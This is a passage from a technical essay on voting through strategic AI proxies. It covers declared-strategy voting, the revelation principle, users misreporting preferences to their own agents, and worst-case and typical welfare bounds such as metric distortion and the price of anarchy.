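and the computer votes for the candidate with the highest gain. Suppose a voter's utility is 1 for Perot, 0.6 for Clinton and 0 for Bush, and that Perot is equally likely to tie with either rival. The computer then deserts Perot if a tie between Clinton and Bush is more than three times as likely as each of the ties involving him. Cranor's main way of estimating these probabilities, as LeGrand describes it, treats each candidate's current vote share as the centre of a bell curve for the final share and calculates how likely each pair is to tie.

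In *Declared-Strategy Voting System Design*, Cranor describes two ways to run the system. In one, *ballot-by-ballot* mode, the computer goes through the voters in random order and chooses each vote based on the tally so far. Cranor compares this with a vote at a small British software company, whose managing director asked his five employees which online newsgroups to keep. They disliked the result and voted again several times, knowing one another's preferences, but the results were not much better. He then had them vote one after another in random order, each seeing the earlier votes, and everyone was satisfied.

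In *batch* mode, the computer starts from the honest tally and recalculates all the votes at once, repeating until they stop changing. This is simultaneous revision, so it can also cycle, and the organiser needs a rule for when to stop.

Cranor wanted people to express their real opinions without weakening their votes, and to vote strategically without studying polls or decision theory. LeGrand also describes the hope that if the computer already does everything it can for each voter, lying to it should only backfire.

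### What the simulations and the survey found

In *Case Study*, Cranor simulated the 1992 election using 2,171 survey respondents' ratings of the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. Clinton still won, but with many more votes, and Perot received far fewer. In ballot-by-ballot mode, the winner was the same in at least 97% of runs.

The system made more difference in some smaller votes. When Cranor asked students to rate possible times for a course, 8 a.m. was the most common first choice, although two-thirds of them preferred 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. In ballot-by-ballot mode, 6 p.m. received 42% of the vote on average and 8 a.m. received 32%. However, 8 a.m. won more runs, so the outcome depended heavily on the random order of the ballots.

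These simulations show what the system would do with honest ratings. The respondents had nothing to gain by lying, so the simulations can't show whether people would rate honestly if the computer used their ratings to cast real votes.

Cranor also surveyed 171 students for *Acceptability Study*. She asked them to imagine that the computer had voted for their second choice because their first was unlikely to win. They rated its performance from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). The average rating was 2.85 if their second choice won and 2.50 if their last choice won, although the computer had made the same decision in both cases. About three-quarters of the students would let it vote for their second choice under some conditions. But on average the students considered the system slightly less fair than plurality, and some didn't trust a computer to decide for them. Attitudes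 may well have changed since 1996.

### What the revelation principle requires

The *revelation principle*, a general result in economics, seems to support the argument for honesty. Whitmeyer (2026) gives the standard version in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*: any equilibrium outcome of a procedure can also be reached by a procedure in which people simply report their private information and honesty is an equilibrium.

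Suppose people vote once by secret ballot. Each has a plan that specifies which ballot to cast for every set of preferences she might have, and nobody could do better on average by switching to another plan. Now suppose that each person instead tells a computer her preferences, and it casts the ballot her plan prescribes for them. If she lies, the computer casts a ballot she could have cast herself. Casting that ballot would not have improved her result on average, so she has no reason to lie.

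This reasoning holds only if her lie changes no ballot except her own. The computer must therefore choose each other voter's ballot from that voter's stated preferences alone. Proxies that respond to a tally also react to what she told her own proxy.

One could treat a proxy's whole rule for responding to tallies as its user's plan. The principle then applies if no user could gain by having her proxy respond differently at any point. But a proxy that always plays its best response to the current tally may not meet this condition, because casting a worse ballot now can lead other proxies to change their ballots in ways that help its user later.

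Even when the principle applies, honesty is best only on average, given what users know about one another. A user who learns how the others will vote may still do better by lying.

There may also be equilibria in which people lie. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, two people each report a 0 or a 1, and each loses a point if one lies while the other tells the truth. It is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but also for both to lie. Whitmeyer proves that a designer can rely on the principle in every setting only if she assumes that people will play the equilibrium she likes best. In some settings, carefully chosen payments can eliminate the other equilibria, but few elections could use such payments.

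### A new voting rule that users can manipulate

The proxies and the voting rule together form a new voting rule that takes users' rankings and returns a winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it too. Suppose users may state any ranking, at least three candidates can win, no user is a dictator, and the procedure always ends with one winner without relying on chance. Then, for some set of preferences, a user can gain by lying to her own proxy.

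Users can sometimes gain by lying to their own proxy, however clever the proxies are, whichever equilibrium they reach and however the organiser stops them if they cycle. Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't prevent this, because Gibbard's broader result covers anything that users might submit. LeGrand reaches the same conclusion about declared-strategy voting.

An election with 42 voters shows how such a lie can work. Seventeen rank A>C>B, 13 rank B>C>A and 12 rank C>A>B. They use plurality, and their trembling-hand proxies all start by voting for their users' stated favourites. One simultaneous update is enough here, by a theorem in *Trembling toward Duverger*, for every proxy to move to whichever of the two leaders its user prefers:

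| What users tell their proxies | First tally (A–B–C) | Final tally (A–B–C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tells the truth | 17–13–12 | 29–13–0 | A |
| One of B's supporters claims to rank C>B>A | 17–12–13 | 17–0–25 | C |

The voter who lies benefits because she prefers C to A. When everyone is honest, A wins by 16 votes, and nothing her proxy could do at that point would change the winner. Her lie puts C ahead of B in the first tally, which changes 24 other ballots. C's 12 supporters stay with C instead of moving to A, and B's other 12 supporters move to C.

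The lie is also risky. If the race had come down to B and C, her proxy would have voted for C, even though she prefers B.

With these preferences, the proxies turn plurality into instant-runoff voting, because they abandon whichever candidate comes last in the first tally, just as instant-runoff would eliminate her. The same lie would also work if the voters ranked the candidates themselves under instant-runoff. Voters therefore still have a reason to misreport, but their opportunities to gain from it are those of instant-runoff instead of plurality.

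In the 41-voter election, B leads C by six votes in the honest tally, so several voters must lie to move C into second place. Four of B's supporters are enough. If they claim to rank C>B>A, the first tally is 17 for A, 13 for C and 11 for B, and C then beats A 24–17.

But A's supporters can lie too. If three of them respond by claiming to rank B>A>C, A and B each start with 14 votes and C with 13. The proxies then stop voting for C, and A wins 23–18. If five of B's supporters lie instead of four, C starts with 14 votes and B with 10, and A's supporters can no longer get A elected by pretending to favour B.

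Users who lie to their proxies therefore have to anticipate one another's lies, which is the kind of problem the proxies were meant to solve. A user could have a second AI agent decide what to tell the first, but the theorem would then apply to the entire arrangement, including the second agent.

### How hard such lies are to find

Cranor was aware of the problem. *Evaluation Criteria* gives an example with 21 voters, of whom ten support a, six support c and five support b. In batch mode, b's supporters move to c, who beats a. If three of a's supporters learn the others' preferences, they can change the result by claiming to like b best, which leaves c with the fewest first-choice votes.

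Cranor argues that such lies are harder to find than ordinary misreports because a voter may need to know how strongly the others feel, as well as how they rank the candidates. In the 42-voter election, though, a voter can find such a lie from the rankings alone.

Chance makes lying riskier. In ballot-by-ballot mode, a lie that works for one order of voters may backfire for another. But this doesn't guarantee honesty, because only a narrow class of lotteries is completely immune to misreporting. Chance also means that the same ballots can elect different winners, which many of the surveyed students complained about.

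LeGrand considered whether successful lies might be too hard to compute. He designed a voting strategy that makes batch mode with plurality always elect the instant-runoff winner. If the system uses this strategy for everyone, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, as it is under instant-runoff. LeGrand points out that a simple method could still usually work. With three candidates, a user has only six rankings to try.

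In *Conclusions* (1996), written for a paper with Cytron, Cranor calls the system "somewhat manipulable". She writes that to be less manipulable, the system would have to find these more sophisticated strategies for each voter, and she leaves open whether it always could. In the 42-voter election, a proxy that looked ahead could vote for C at the start without its user having to lie. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no such improvement can make honesty the best strategy for every set of preferences.

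### Why honesty works when proxies average numbers

When proxies report numbers and the organiser takes the average, users do best by telling their proxies the truth. LeGrand proves this for a system that collects each user's ideal outcome and computes the equilibrium average.

If the equilibrium average is below a user's ideal, her proxy is already reporting the highest number allowed, so telling it a higher ideal changes nothing. Telling it a lower one either leaves the average where it is or moves it further from her ideal. The same reasoning works in reverse if the average is above her ideal.

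In the earlier example, three users want 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, and the equilibrium average is 0.40. If the first user claims to want 0, the average is still 0.40. If she claims to want 0.5, the average rises to 0.5, which is worse for her.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes voters can have any preferences. As LeGrand and colleagues stress, the result here requires single-peaked preferences. That assumption is reasonable for a film's score but not for every budget. A voter might think paying for half a bridge is worse than paying for a whole bridge or none.

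Single-peaked preferences alone aren't enough to make telling the proxy the truth optimal. In the 42-voter election, all the true rankings fit on a line from A through C to B, and so does the lie. The incentive to lie also depends on how the voting rule and the proxies' behaviour combine. Strategic averaging produces the same outcome as a median rule, which is immune to misreporting when preferences are single-peaked, but trembling-hand proxies under plurality produce a runoff, which can still be manipulated.

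Other proxies can produce a better combination. If the 41 voters use approval voting and their proxies follow Laslier's Leader Rule, C wins whenever C is the Condorcet winner on the stated preferences and those preferences fit on the line. B's supporters then have no need to lie, because C wins anyway. A's supporters can't elect A by claiming another ranking that fits on the line. If at least six of them claimed to rank B>C>A, C would lose, but the winner would be B, their last choice.

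### Misleading a learning agent

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied the same question for software that learns by playing a game repeatedly. Each user tells her agent what she wants, and the agents then play many rounds for their users. The agents minimise regret, which means that in the long run each does about as well as if it had played the best single action in every round. The users are in effect playing a game of their own, in which their moves are what they tell their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan call this game *manipulation-free* if honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, which it often is not.

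In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Making one unit costs each firm 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. But if one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more and the other agent cuts back, which raises the lying firm's profit to 1/32.

If both firms lie, they end up worse off than if both had been honest. In equilibrium, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50. In other games that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, both users gain from lying to their agents, or both do as well as they would have by being honest.

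Their results for auctions show that the effect of the agents depends on the rules. In Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, two bidders tell their agents what an item is worth to them, and the agents compete for identical items in a long series of auctions:

| Auction | What bidders pay | What to tell one's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | The winner pays the second-highest bid | An exaggerated value can pay off |
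| First-price | The winner pays her own bid | The true value |
| Generalised first-price, with two advertising slots | Each advertiser pays her own bid for every click | In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates her value somewhat |

People who bid for themselves in a second-price auction do best by bidding their true value. Agents that use a common learning method called multiplicative weights don't reliably learn to do this. If one agent's stated value is 1 and the other's is 0.5, the first soon wins every time. The second then gets nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to bid its full value, and the average price falls to about 0.27.

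A user who values the item at 0.4 can gain by lying to her agent. If she tells it the truth, she always loses to a rival who values the item at 0.5, but if she claims a value of 1, she always wins and pays about 0.27 on average. A long initial phase of random bidding would keep the price from falling this low, because the agents then learn to bid their full values.

In first-price auctions, people who bid for themselves have good reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, but agents can make this reduction for their users. If the agents' bidding settles down, the user who values the item more wins and pays about what it is worth to the other user, as in an ideal second-price auction, so users do best by telling their agents what the item is really worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this only for regret-minimising agents that rarely repeat actions with a poor record. Other regret-minimising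 agents can end up sharing the wins at much lower prices.

In the auction with two advertising slots, the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the other. When both users value a click equally and tell their agents the lies that are optimal in equilibrium, the users keep 89% of the total value and the auctioneer gets 11%. If both users were honest with their agents, the auctioneer would get 31%.

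A voting rule that rewards honesty when people vote directly can reward lying when they vote through proxies, and the reverse can also happen. An organiser who adopts a strategy-proof rule would have to check that it still works with the proxies people use.

### What honest instructions change

Even when users have no reason to lie to their proxies, their honesty doesn't by itself improve the outcome. In the revelation principle, a computer carries out users' strategies for them, so they can report honestly and the outcome stays the same. In the clinic example, the clinic ends up at kilometre 4 whether users exaggerate their own reports or tell the truth to proxies that exaggerate for them.

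The outcome can therefore be bad even if every user tells her proxy the truth. In Bailey and Tovey's example, three users average points in a square. None can gain by misleading her proxy if each cares about the two coordinates separately. But the outcome is still further from each user's ideal than the average of their true ideals would be.

Honest instructions can provide information about voters' preferences. Cranor notes that under declared-strategy voting, the stated ratings remain available after the election and show whether voters greatly preferred the winner or only slightly. An organiser could also calculate who would have won if everyone had voted honestly. The organiser has these ratings because voters give them to the central computer. If each user has her own AI proxy, the organiser may receive only the strategic ballots.

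Users may also state their preferences incompletely, because explaining them takes effort. In Chen and colleagues' model, which averages the representatives' reports, two users are tempted to free-ride if their preferences differ in the same direction from what the AI assumes people want. If one reveals enough to pull the team decision their way, the other reveals nothing, and her representative reports what people in general want. Neither user has lied, but the reports understate how far their preferences differ from the average person's.

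## The worst case: strategic proxies compared with honest reports

When proxies settle on a poor outcome, strategy isn't necessarily to blame. Honest ballots can also elect the wrong candidate, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter feels. For any one election, we can separate the two effects by splitting the total loss of welfare:

$$\frac{\text{best}}{\text{equilibrium}}=\frac{\text{best}}{\text{honest}}\times\frac{\text{honest}}{\text{equilibrium}}.$$

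Here "best" is the highest welfare that any candidate offers, "honest" is the welfare of the candidate who wins on honest ballots, and "equilibrium" is the welfare of the candidate whom the strategic proxies elect. The *honest loss* is best/honest, which is never below 1. The *strategic factor* is honest/equilibrium, which is above 1 if strategy lowers welfare and below 1 if it raises it. For costs, such as distances, the ratios are inverted.

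In the 41-voter plurality election, A wins on honest ballots, and C wins if nine of B's supporters switch to C. Whether that switch helps depends on how much people care, which the ballots don't show:

| What the 41 voters care about | Honest loss | Strategic factor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the road, with A at kilometre 0, C at 4 and B at 10 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1 |
| A's supporters are indifferent, B's like C as much as B, and C's care only about C | 3.9 | 0.26 | 1 |
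| A's and B's supporters care only about their favourites, and C's like A as much as C | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The total loss can't fall below 1, so strategy can at most undo the honest loss. The election with the largest honest loss may not be the one where strategy does the most damage, so multiplying the two worst cases gives only an upper limit on the total.

### What honest ballots already lose

If voters prefer candidates who are closer to them, even the best voting rule that doesn't use chance can pick a candidate whose total distance from the voters is three times the smallest possible. Suppose half the voters prefer a to b and the other half prefer b to a. The rule has to pick one of them, say a. But b's supporters may all live beside b, while a's supporters live halfway between the two and only just prefer a. If the candidates are one kilometre apart and there are $n$ voters, the total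 distance is $3n/4$ for a and $n/4$ for b. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) uses an example with these distances to show that no rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using chance. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020), found a rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 3.

Most familiar rules do worse. The limits below come from Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, and Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*:

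| Rule | Distortion with $n$ honest voters and $m$ candidates |
|---|---|
| Plurality Veto | 3 |
| Random dictatorship (a random voter's favourite wins) | 3 |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Instant-runoff | Grows no faster than $\log m$ and at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log m}$ |
| Plurality | $2m-1$ |
| Borda | $2m-1$ |
| Veto | $2n-1$ |

Plurality Veto is a simpler rule than the one from 2020. Each candidate starts with one point for each first-choice vote. The voters then take turns, and each removes a point from the candidate she likes least among those who still have points. The last candidate with any points wins. In the 41-voter election, either A or C wins, depending on the order in which the voters take their turns.

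Plurality does badly when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose $n$ voters divide their first choices equally among $m$ candidates, and candidate $a$ wins the tie. The other candidates and their supporters are all at one spot, and $a$'s supporters are halfway between that spot and $a$. If $a$ is one kilometre from the spot, the voters' total distance is $n/(2m)+n(m-1)/m$ to $a$ and $n/(2m)$ to any other candidate. The ratio is $2m-1$, which is 19 for ten candidates.

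The ballots of a particular election may rule out such extremes. Wherever the 41 voters live, A's total distance is at most 2.5 times the best candidate's. It reaches this limit if A stands at kilometre 0, C at 10 and B at 20, and their supporters live at kilometres 5, 10 and 15 respectively. The voters' distances then total 400 kilometres to A and 160 to C.

Rules that use chance can guarantee a distortion below 3, as Seddighin (2026) notes in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*. Cai and colleagues' rule guarantees 2.1248, and no rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126. Less information makes the problem harder. AI developers often ask people to compare pairs of outputs, which reveals only how many people prefer one option to another. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) show in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that rules limited to these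 totals can't guarantee less than 3.11 without using chance. Their rule guarantees 3.93.

These figures also assume that every ballot matches the voter's true ranking, but even a faithful proxy will sometimes get its user's preferences wrong. Goyal and Sarmasarkar study voters who rank candidates partly at random but are more likely to put a closer one first. In one version of the model, where a candidate's strength falls with the square of her distance from the voter, Copeland's distortion in large elections is at most 2. Random dictatorship's distortion grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of candidates, and Plurality Veto's also grows with $m$. A rule with the best guarantee for exact rankings may therefore be a poor choice for error-prone proxies.

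### Equilibria that start from honest ballots

Strategy can do unlimited harm if any Nash equilibrium counts, since even a unanimous vote for a candidate a thousand kilometres from everybody is one. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad is Selfish Voting?*, therefore count only equilibria that voters can reach from honest ballots through a series of best responses. They call the worst loss among these the *dynamic price of anarchy*:

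$$\mathrm{DPoA}(f)=\max_{\sigma}\ \max_{\sigma'\in \mathrm{NE}(\sigma)}\ \frac{\mathrm{sc}(f(\sigma),\sigma)}{\mathrm{sc}(f(\sigma'),\sigma)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the set of honest rankings, $\mathrm{NE}(\sigma)$ contains the equilibria that voters can reach from $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{sc}(c,\sigma)$ is the score that the rule $f$ gives candidate $c$ on honest ballots. Under plurality, this score is the number of voters who truly rank $c$ first.

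For plurality, the equilibrium winner has at most one honest vote fewer than the honest winner. This follows from the convergence proof for plurality if proxies make their best direct replies. Brânzei and colleagues show that the restriction to direct replies is unnecessary, because best responses that start from honest ballots are always direct. The honest winner has at least $n/m$ votes, so the ratio is at most $1+2m/n$ when there are at least twice as many voters as candidates.

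Under veto with three candidates, the loss is again at most one point. From four candidates on, the ratio can be roughly as large as the number of candidates. The smallest case of Brânzei and colleagues' construction has 53 voters, of whom two reject the honest winner and 37 reject a candidate called c. Since c seems to have no chance, 26 of these 37 use their vetoes to influence which of the other candidates wins. After 40 changes, only 11 voters still reject c and each rival has at least 12 rejections, so c wins. If one of the 26 went back to rejecting c, c would tie for first place and still win the tie-break.

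In some steps of this sequence, a proxy rejects a candidate other than the current winner. Proxies that make only direct replies always reject the current winner, so they couldn't follow this sequence, though they might reach a bad equilibrium through a different one.

The Borda construction is more extreme. All but two voters rank a candidate z last, and several others are tied for the lead. A voter can help her favourite by moving z up to second place, which pushes the other leaders down a place. This seems safe because z is so far behind. But as more voters do it, z catches up, and a few final changes elect z. Under honest reports, the ratio of the original winner's score to z's grows in proportion to the number of voters.

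Brânzei and colleagues call these results "very good" for plurality, "not bad" for veto and "very bad" for Borda, although they haven't proved that Borda is worse than veto. This ranking compares each rule only with its own honest result, so plurality isn't necessarily the best rule overall. The honest winner always has the highest honest score, so the honest loss is always 1. The measure also counts a switch from A to C in the 41-voter election as a loss, from 17 first choices to nine, even though C is the Condorcet winner.

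Brânzei and colleagues concede that measuring quality by scores is perhaps the most debatable part of their model, and Anagnostides and colleagues argue for using distortion instead. Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, object to the restriction on equilibria because the honest ballots in a large electorate are almost always an equilibrium already, which leaves almost nothing to measure.

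### Losses that first choices don't show

Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, keep the same voting process but measure welfare differently. They imagine a website where users can change their votes at any time and a virtual assistant recommends when to do so. In the worst case, the order of changes is as harmful as possible. Each voter gets utility $u_1$ if her first choice wins, $u_2$ if her second choice wins, and so on down to $u_m$. The loss is the honest winner's total welfare minus that of the worst equilibrium winner. If there are more than $2m$ voters, Kavner and Xia prove that

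$$(u_2-u_m)\Big(\frac nm-2\Big)\;\le\;\text{largest possible loss}\;\le\;n\,u_1.$$

So the loss can grow in proportion to the number of voters, even though the equilibrium winner has at most one first choice fewer than the honest winner. Their construction makes two candidates tie for the lead. A narrow majority prefers the one who loses the tie, but many voters rank that candidate last. With three candidates and 44 voters, it looks like this:

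- 15 voters rank A>C>B.
- 15 voters rank B>A>C.
- Eight voters rank C>B>A.
- Six voters rank C>A>B.

In the honest vote, A and B get 15 votes each and C gets 14, and A wins on a tie-break. C's supporters then switch one at a time, some to B and some to A, until B wins by 22 to 21, with one vote left for C. A majority of 23 to 21 prefers B to A, but 21 voters rank B last and only eight rank A last. If each voter gets 1 when either of their top two choices wins and 0 when their last choice wins, total welfare falls from 36 to 23. By Brânzei and colleagues' measure there is no loss, because A and B have 15 first choices each.

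The total loss grows with the number of voters, but the loss per voter stays about the same, at roughly 0.3 in this example. The two theorems together also imply that, if no utility is negative, the best candidate's welfare is at most about $m$ times the equilibrium winner's. This is because the equilibrium winner is the first choice of at least $n/m-1$ voters, each of whom gets utility $u_1$, and no candidate's total welfare can exceed $nu_1$.

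### How the organiser breaks ties

The rule for breaking ties can matter a great deal in equilibrium, because many misreports work only by creating or preventing a tie. Bailey and Tovey compare breaking ties by a published order of candidates with breaking them by a random draw. Their voters are minimally dishonest, meaning they lie no more than they need to, but they don't have to start from honest ballots.

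One of their two rules is plurality. Bailey and Tovey rescale its scores so that each candidate gets between 1 point, if nobody ranks her first, and $m$ points, if everybody does. The other is majority judgment, in which voters grade every candidate from 1 to $u$ and the highest median grade wins. The worst ratios between the honest winner's true score and the equilibrium winner's are:

| Rule | Published order | Random draw |
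|---|---|---|
| Plurality, rescaled | $(2m+1)/3$ | $m$ |
| Majority judgment | $u-1$ | The larger of $m(u-1)/(u+m-2)$ and $(u-1)/2$ |

A random draw thus makes the worst case worse for plurality and, with at least three grades and three candidates, better for majority judgment. (The paper's abstract says the opposite, but its theorems are clear.)

The plurality result for ties broken at random comes from an election where C is every voter's favourite. Half the voters rank A second and B last, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose they all vote for their second choices, so A and B tie. If one of A's voters switched to C, B would win outright, which is worse for her than an even chance of A or B. The same holds for B's voters, so no one gains by switching, and C gets no votes despite being everyone's favourite.

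If the tie-breaking order is published, this is no longer an equilibrium, because one side knows that it will lose the tie. Bailey and Tovey's proof implies that with a published order, any candidate whom more than two-thirds of voters rank first wins in every minimally dishonest equilibrium.

A smaller majority isn't always enough. Suppose 27 of 41 voters rank A>C>B, the other 14 rank B>A>C, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. If 15 of A's supporters vote for C and everyone else votes for their favorite, C gets 15 votes, B gets 14, and A gets 12. None of the 15 would gain by switching back to A, because B, their last choice, would then tie with C and win. So C wins even though nobody ranks C first and a large majority ranks A first.

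Under majority judgment, a published tie-breaking order can help a single liar. Suppose one voter gives her favourite the top grade, and her grades decide the median for every other candidate. By lowering those grades to 1, she can bring all the medians down to 1, so that every candidate ties. Her favourite then wins for certain if listed first in the published order, but with a chance of only $1/m$ if the tie is broken by a random draw.

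### Why coordinated proxies can guarantee a factor of three

In both plurality examples, the proxies are stuck because each reconsiders its ballot alone. If the proxies for all the users who rank the same candidate first switched back together, they would elect that candidate. In a strong equilibrium, no group of proxies can change their ballots together and all get a better result. When preferences depend on distance, this is enough to limit the total loss.

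Let $p$ be the share of the $n$ voters who prefer candidate $W$ to candidate $X$, and let $d(v,W)$ be voter $v$'s distance from $W$.

1. A voter who prefers $W$ is at least as close to $W$ as to $X$, so $d(W,X)\le d(v,W)+d(v,X)\le 2d(v,X)$.
2. Adding this up over the $pn$ voters who prefer $W$ gives $pn\,d(W,X)\le 2\,\mathrm{cost}(X)$.
3. Every other voter has $d(v,W)\le d(v,X)+d(W,X)$, so $\mathrm{cost}(W)\le\mathrm{cost}(X)+(1-p)n\,d(W,X)$.
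4. Together, these give $\mathrm{cost}(W)\le\left(\frac2p-1\right)\mathrm{cost}(X)$.

If at least half the voters prefer $W$ to $X$, then $W$'s total distance is at most three times $X$'s. This is why Charikar and colleagues call 3 a critical threshold.

Suppose the number of voters is odd and $W$ wins in a strong equilibrium under plurality. By Sertel and Sanver's theorem, $W$ is then the Condorcet winner, so $W$'s total distance is at most three times the best possible, whereas honest plurality guarantees only a factor of $2m-1$. The bound of three combines known results about strong equilibria and distances. Anagnostides and colleagues note a related link between distortion and the core, a cooperative game theory concept that also concerns groups with no reason to break away.

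The same formula shows why uncoordinated proxies don't bring this improvement. A candidate's first-choice supporters prefer her to every rival, so $p$ is at least her share of first choices. For the honest plurality winner, this share is at least $1/m$, which gives the limit of $2m-1$. If proxies start honest and revise one at a time, the final winner may have one fewer first choice than the honest winner, and the limit rises slightly. The limit can't fall much, because no single proxy can gain by changing its vote if the honest winner leads by at least two votes. In the earlier example where similar candidates split the vote, a few extra votes for $a$ would keep the bad result in place.

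In the 41-voter election, C's smallest majority is 24 to 17, so C's total distance is at most about 2.42 times the best candidate's. A's limit on the same ballots is 2.5, so coordination hardly improves the guarantee here.

There may also be no strong equilibrium to reach, as when majority preferences form a cycle. The loss still has a limit. A lemma by Goel and colleagues, which appears in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019), says that if a majority prefers $P$ to $Q$, then for any candidate $Z$,

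$$\mathrm{cost}(P)\le 2\,\mathrm{cost}(Z)+\mathrm{cost}(Q).$$

If $Q$ in turn beats $Z$, then $\mathrm{cost}(Q)$ is at most $3\,\mathrm{cost}(Z)$, so $\mathrm{cost}(P)$ is at most $5\,\mathrm{cost}(Z)$. In a cycle of three, every other candidate either beats the best candidate or beats someone who does, so the winner's total distance is at most five times the lowest. Honest plurality with three candidates has the same limit. The lemma also explains Copeland's distortion of 5, because a Copeland winner beats every rival directly or through one other candidate.

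Even when a strong equilibrium exists, proxies may not find it. In the five-voter example from Goldberg and colleagues, coordinated groups that start from honest ballots can never reach it.

The guarantee also depends on preferences reflecting distance. Suppose 20 voters rank A>C>B, 20 rank B>C>A and one ranks C>A>B, and all care only about their first choices. C is the Condorcet winner, so a unanimous vote for C is a strong equilibrium, but electing C satisfies only one voter. Honest plurality voting elects A on a tie-break and satisfies 20 voters. The strategic factor is 20, and it would grow with the electorate.

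### Simpler rules for proxies

If all proxies followed a suitable rule, they might avoid the worst losses without negotiating in groups. Anagnostides and colleagues consider daily rounds of plurality voting in which everyone sees the totals and the leader on the last day wins. If supporters of the least popular remaining candidate move to their next choice each day, the process elects the instant-runoff winner. The distortion then grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates.

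Trembling-hand proxies that start by reporting honestly don't generally achieve this with more than three candidates, because they go straight to a runoff between the top two. Those two could both be far from a group of similar candidates who together have most of the votes, so the distortion can still grow in proportion to $m$.

Anagnostides and colleagues also design a process whose distortion stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of candidates. The process elects the candidate who needs the fewest levels of preference to get support from at least half the voters. Anagnostides and colleagues proved a limit of 11, and Frank and Peters (2026) lower it to 5 in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*.

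Frank and Peters also propose an even simpler method based on a poll of first choices. Each voter goes down her ranking and approves candidates until those she has approved are the first choices of at least a share $k$ of the electorate. The candidate with the most approvals wins. If everyone follows this method, the distortion is at most

$$\max\left(\frac{2-k}{k},\ \frac{3-k}{1-k}\right),$$

which is lowest, at about 4.24, when $k$ is about 0.382. Small errors in the poll raise the limit only slightly.

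In the 41-voter election, $k=0.382$ means that each voter's approved candidates need at least 16 first choices in total. A's supporters approve only A, B's approve B and C, and C's approve C and A. A wins with 26 approvals to C's 24 and B's 15. If $k=1/2$, A's supporters also approve C, and C wins with 41 approvals. Setting $k=1/2$ has a weaker guarantee, 5, but gives the better result on the original road.

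However, optimising proxies that can coordinate would have reason to break these rules. When $k$ is 0.382, three of C's supporters could elect C by withdrawing their approval of A. When $k$ is one half, 15 of A's supporters could elect A by withdrawing their approval of C.

Random dictatorship avoids the problem, because a voter can only lose by naming anyone except her favourite (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, *On Voting and Facility Location*, 2015). Its distortion of 3 therefore also holds for optimising proxies that report honestly when they have nothing to gain from a lie. But a good worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure a good result in a given election. On the original road, random dictatorship would give an average total distance of about 194 kilometres, compared with 186 for honest plurality and 158 if the proxies coordinated on C.

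## The typical case: when strategic proxies improve the outcome

Plurality counts only first choices, so an honest vote for a hopeless candidate doesn't show which serious contender the voter prefers. If her proxy votes for the contender she prefers instead, the count includes that preference. Strategic voting can therefore improve the outcome, and the worst cases in the previous section may be rare.

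Kavner and Xia illustrate the effect with nine voters:

- Three rank A>C>B.
- Two rank B>C>A, and one ranks B>A>C.
- Three rank C>B>A.

Honest voting gives each candidate three votes, and A wins because ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Yet A would lose a two-way vote to B by 6 to 3 and to C by 5 to 4. When proxies revise one at a time, what happens next depends on who moves first:

- If one of C's supporters moves first, she switches to B, who wins with four votes. Nobody can then get a better result.
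- If one of the two B>C>A voters moves first, she switches to C. The B>A>C voter responds by switching to A, who wins the 4–4 tie. The other B>C>A voter then switches to C, who wins 5–4.

Of the five possible sequences, three elect B and two elect C. If each voter gets 2 points when her first choice wins, 1 for her second and 0 for her last, total welfare is 7 under A, 9 under B and 11 under C. Both outcomes the proxies can reach are therefore better than A, the honest outcome, though B is not the best available. C is the Condorcet winner but loses if one of her supporters moves first.

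### The average gain over random electorates

To find out how typical this example is, Kavner and Xia studied electorates in which every voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. They prove that when proxies start with honest plurality ballots and revise them one at a time, the final winner's expected total welfare exceeds the honest winner's by at least a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters. The result holds even if the order of turns is always the least favourable one, but it requires that voters care whether they get their second choice or their last.

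The gain comes from elections with exactly two potential winners, A and B, where a potential winner is a candidate who is winning or would win with one more vote. Supporters of the other candidates switch in turn, some to A and some to B, and each switch changes the winner. This continues until one side has nobody left to switch, so whichever of A and B more voters prefer wins. The outcome stays the same if that candidate had already won under honest voting, and otherwise the change raises welfare on average.

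Two quantities determine the size of the gain:

$$\underbrace{\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)}_{\text{chance of a near-tie}}\times\underbrace{\Theta(\sqrt n)}_{\text{average gain in a near-tie}}=\Theta(1).$$

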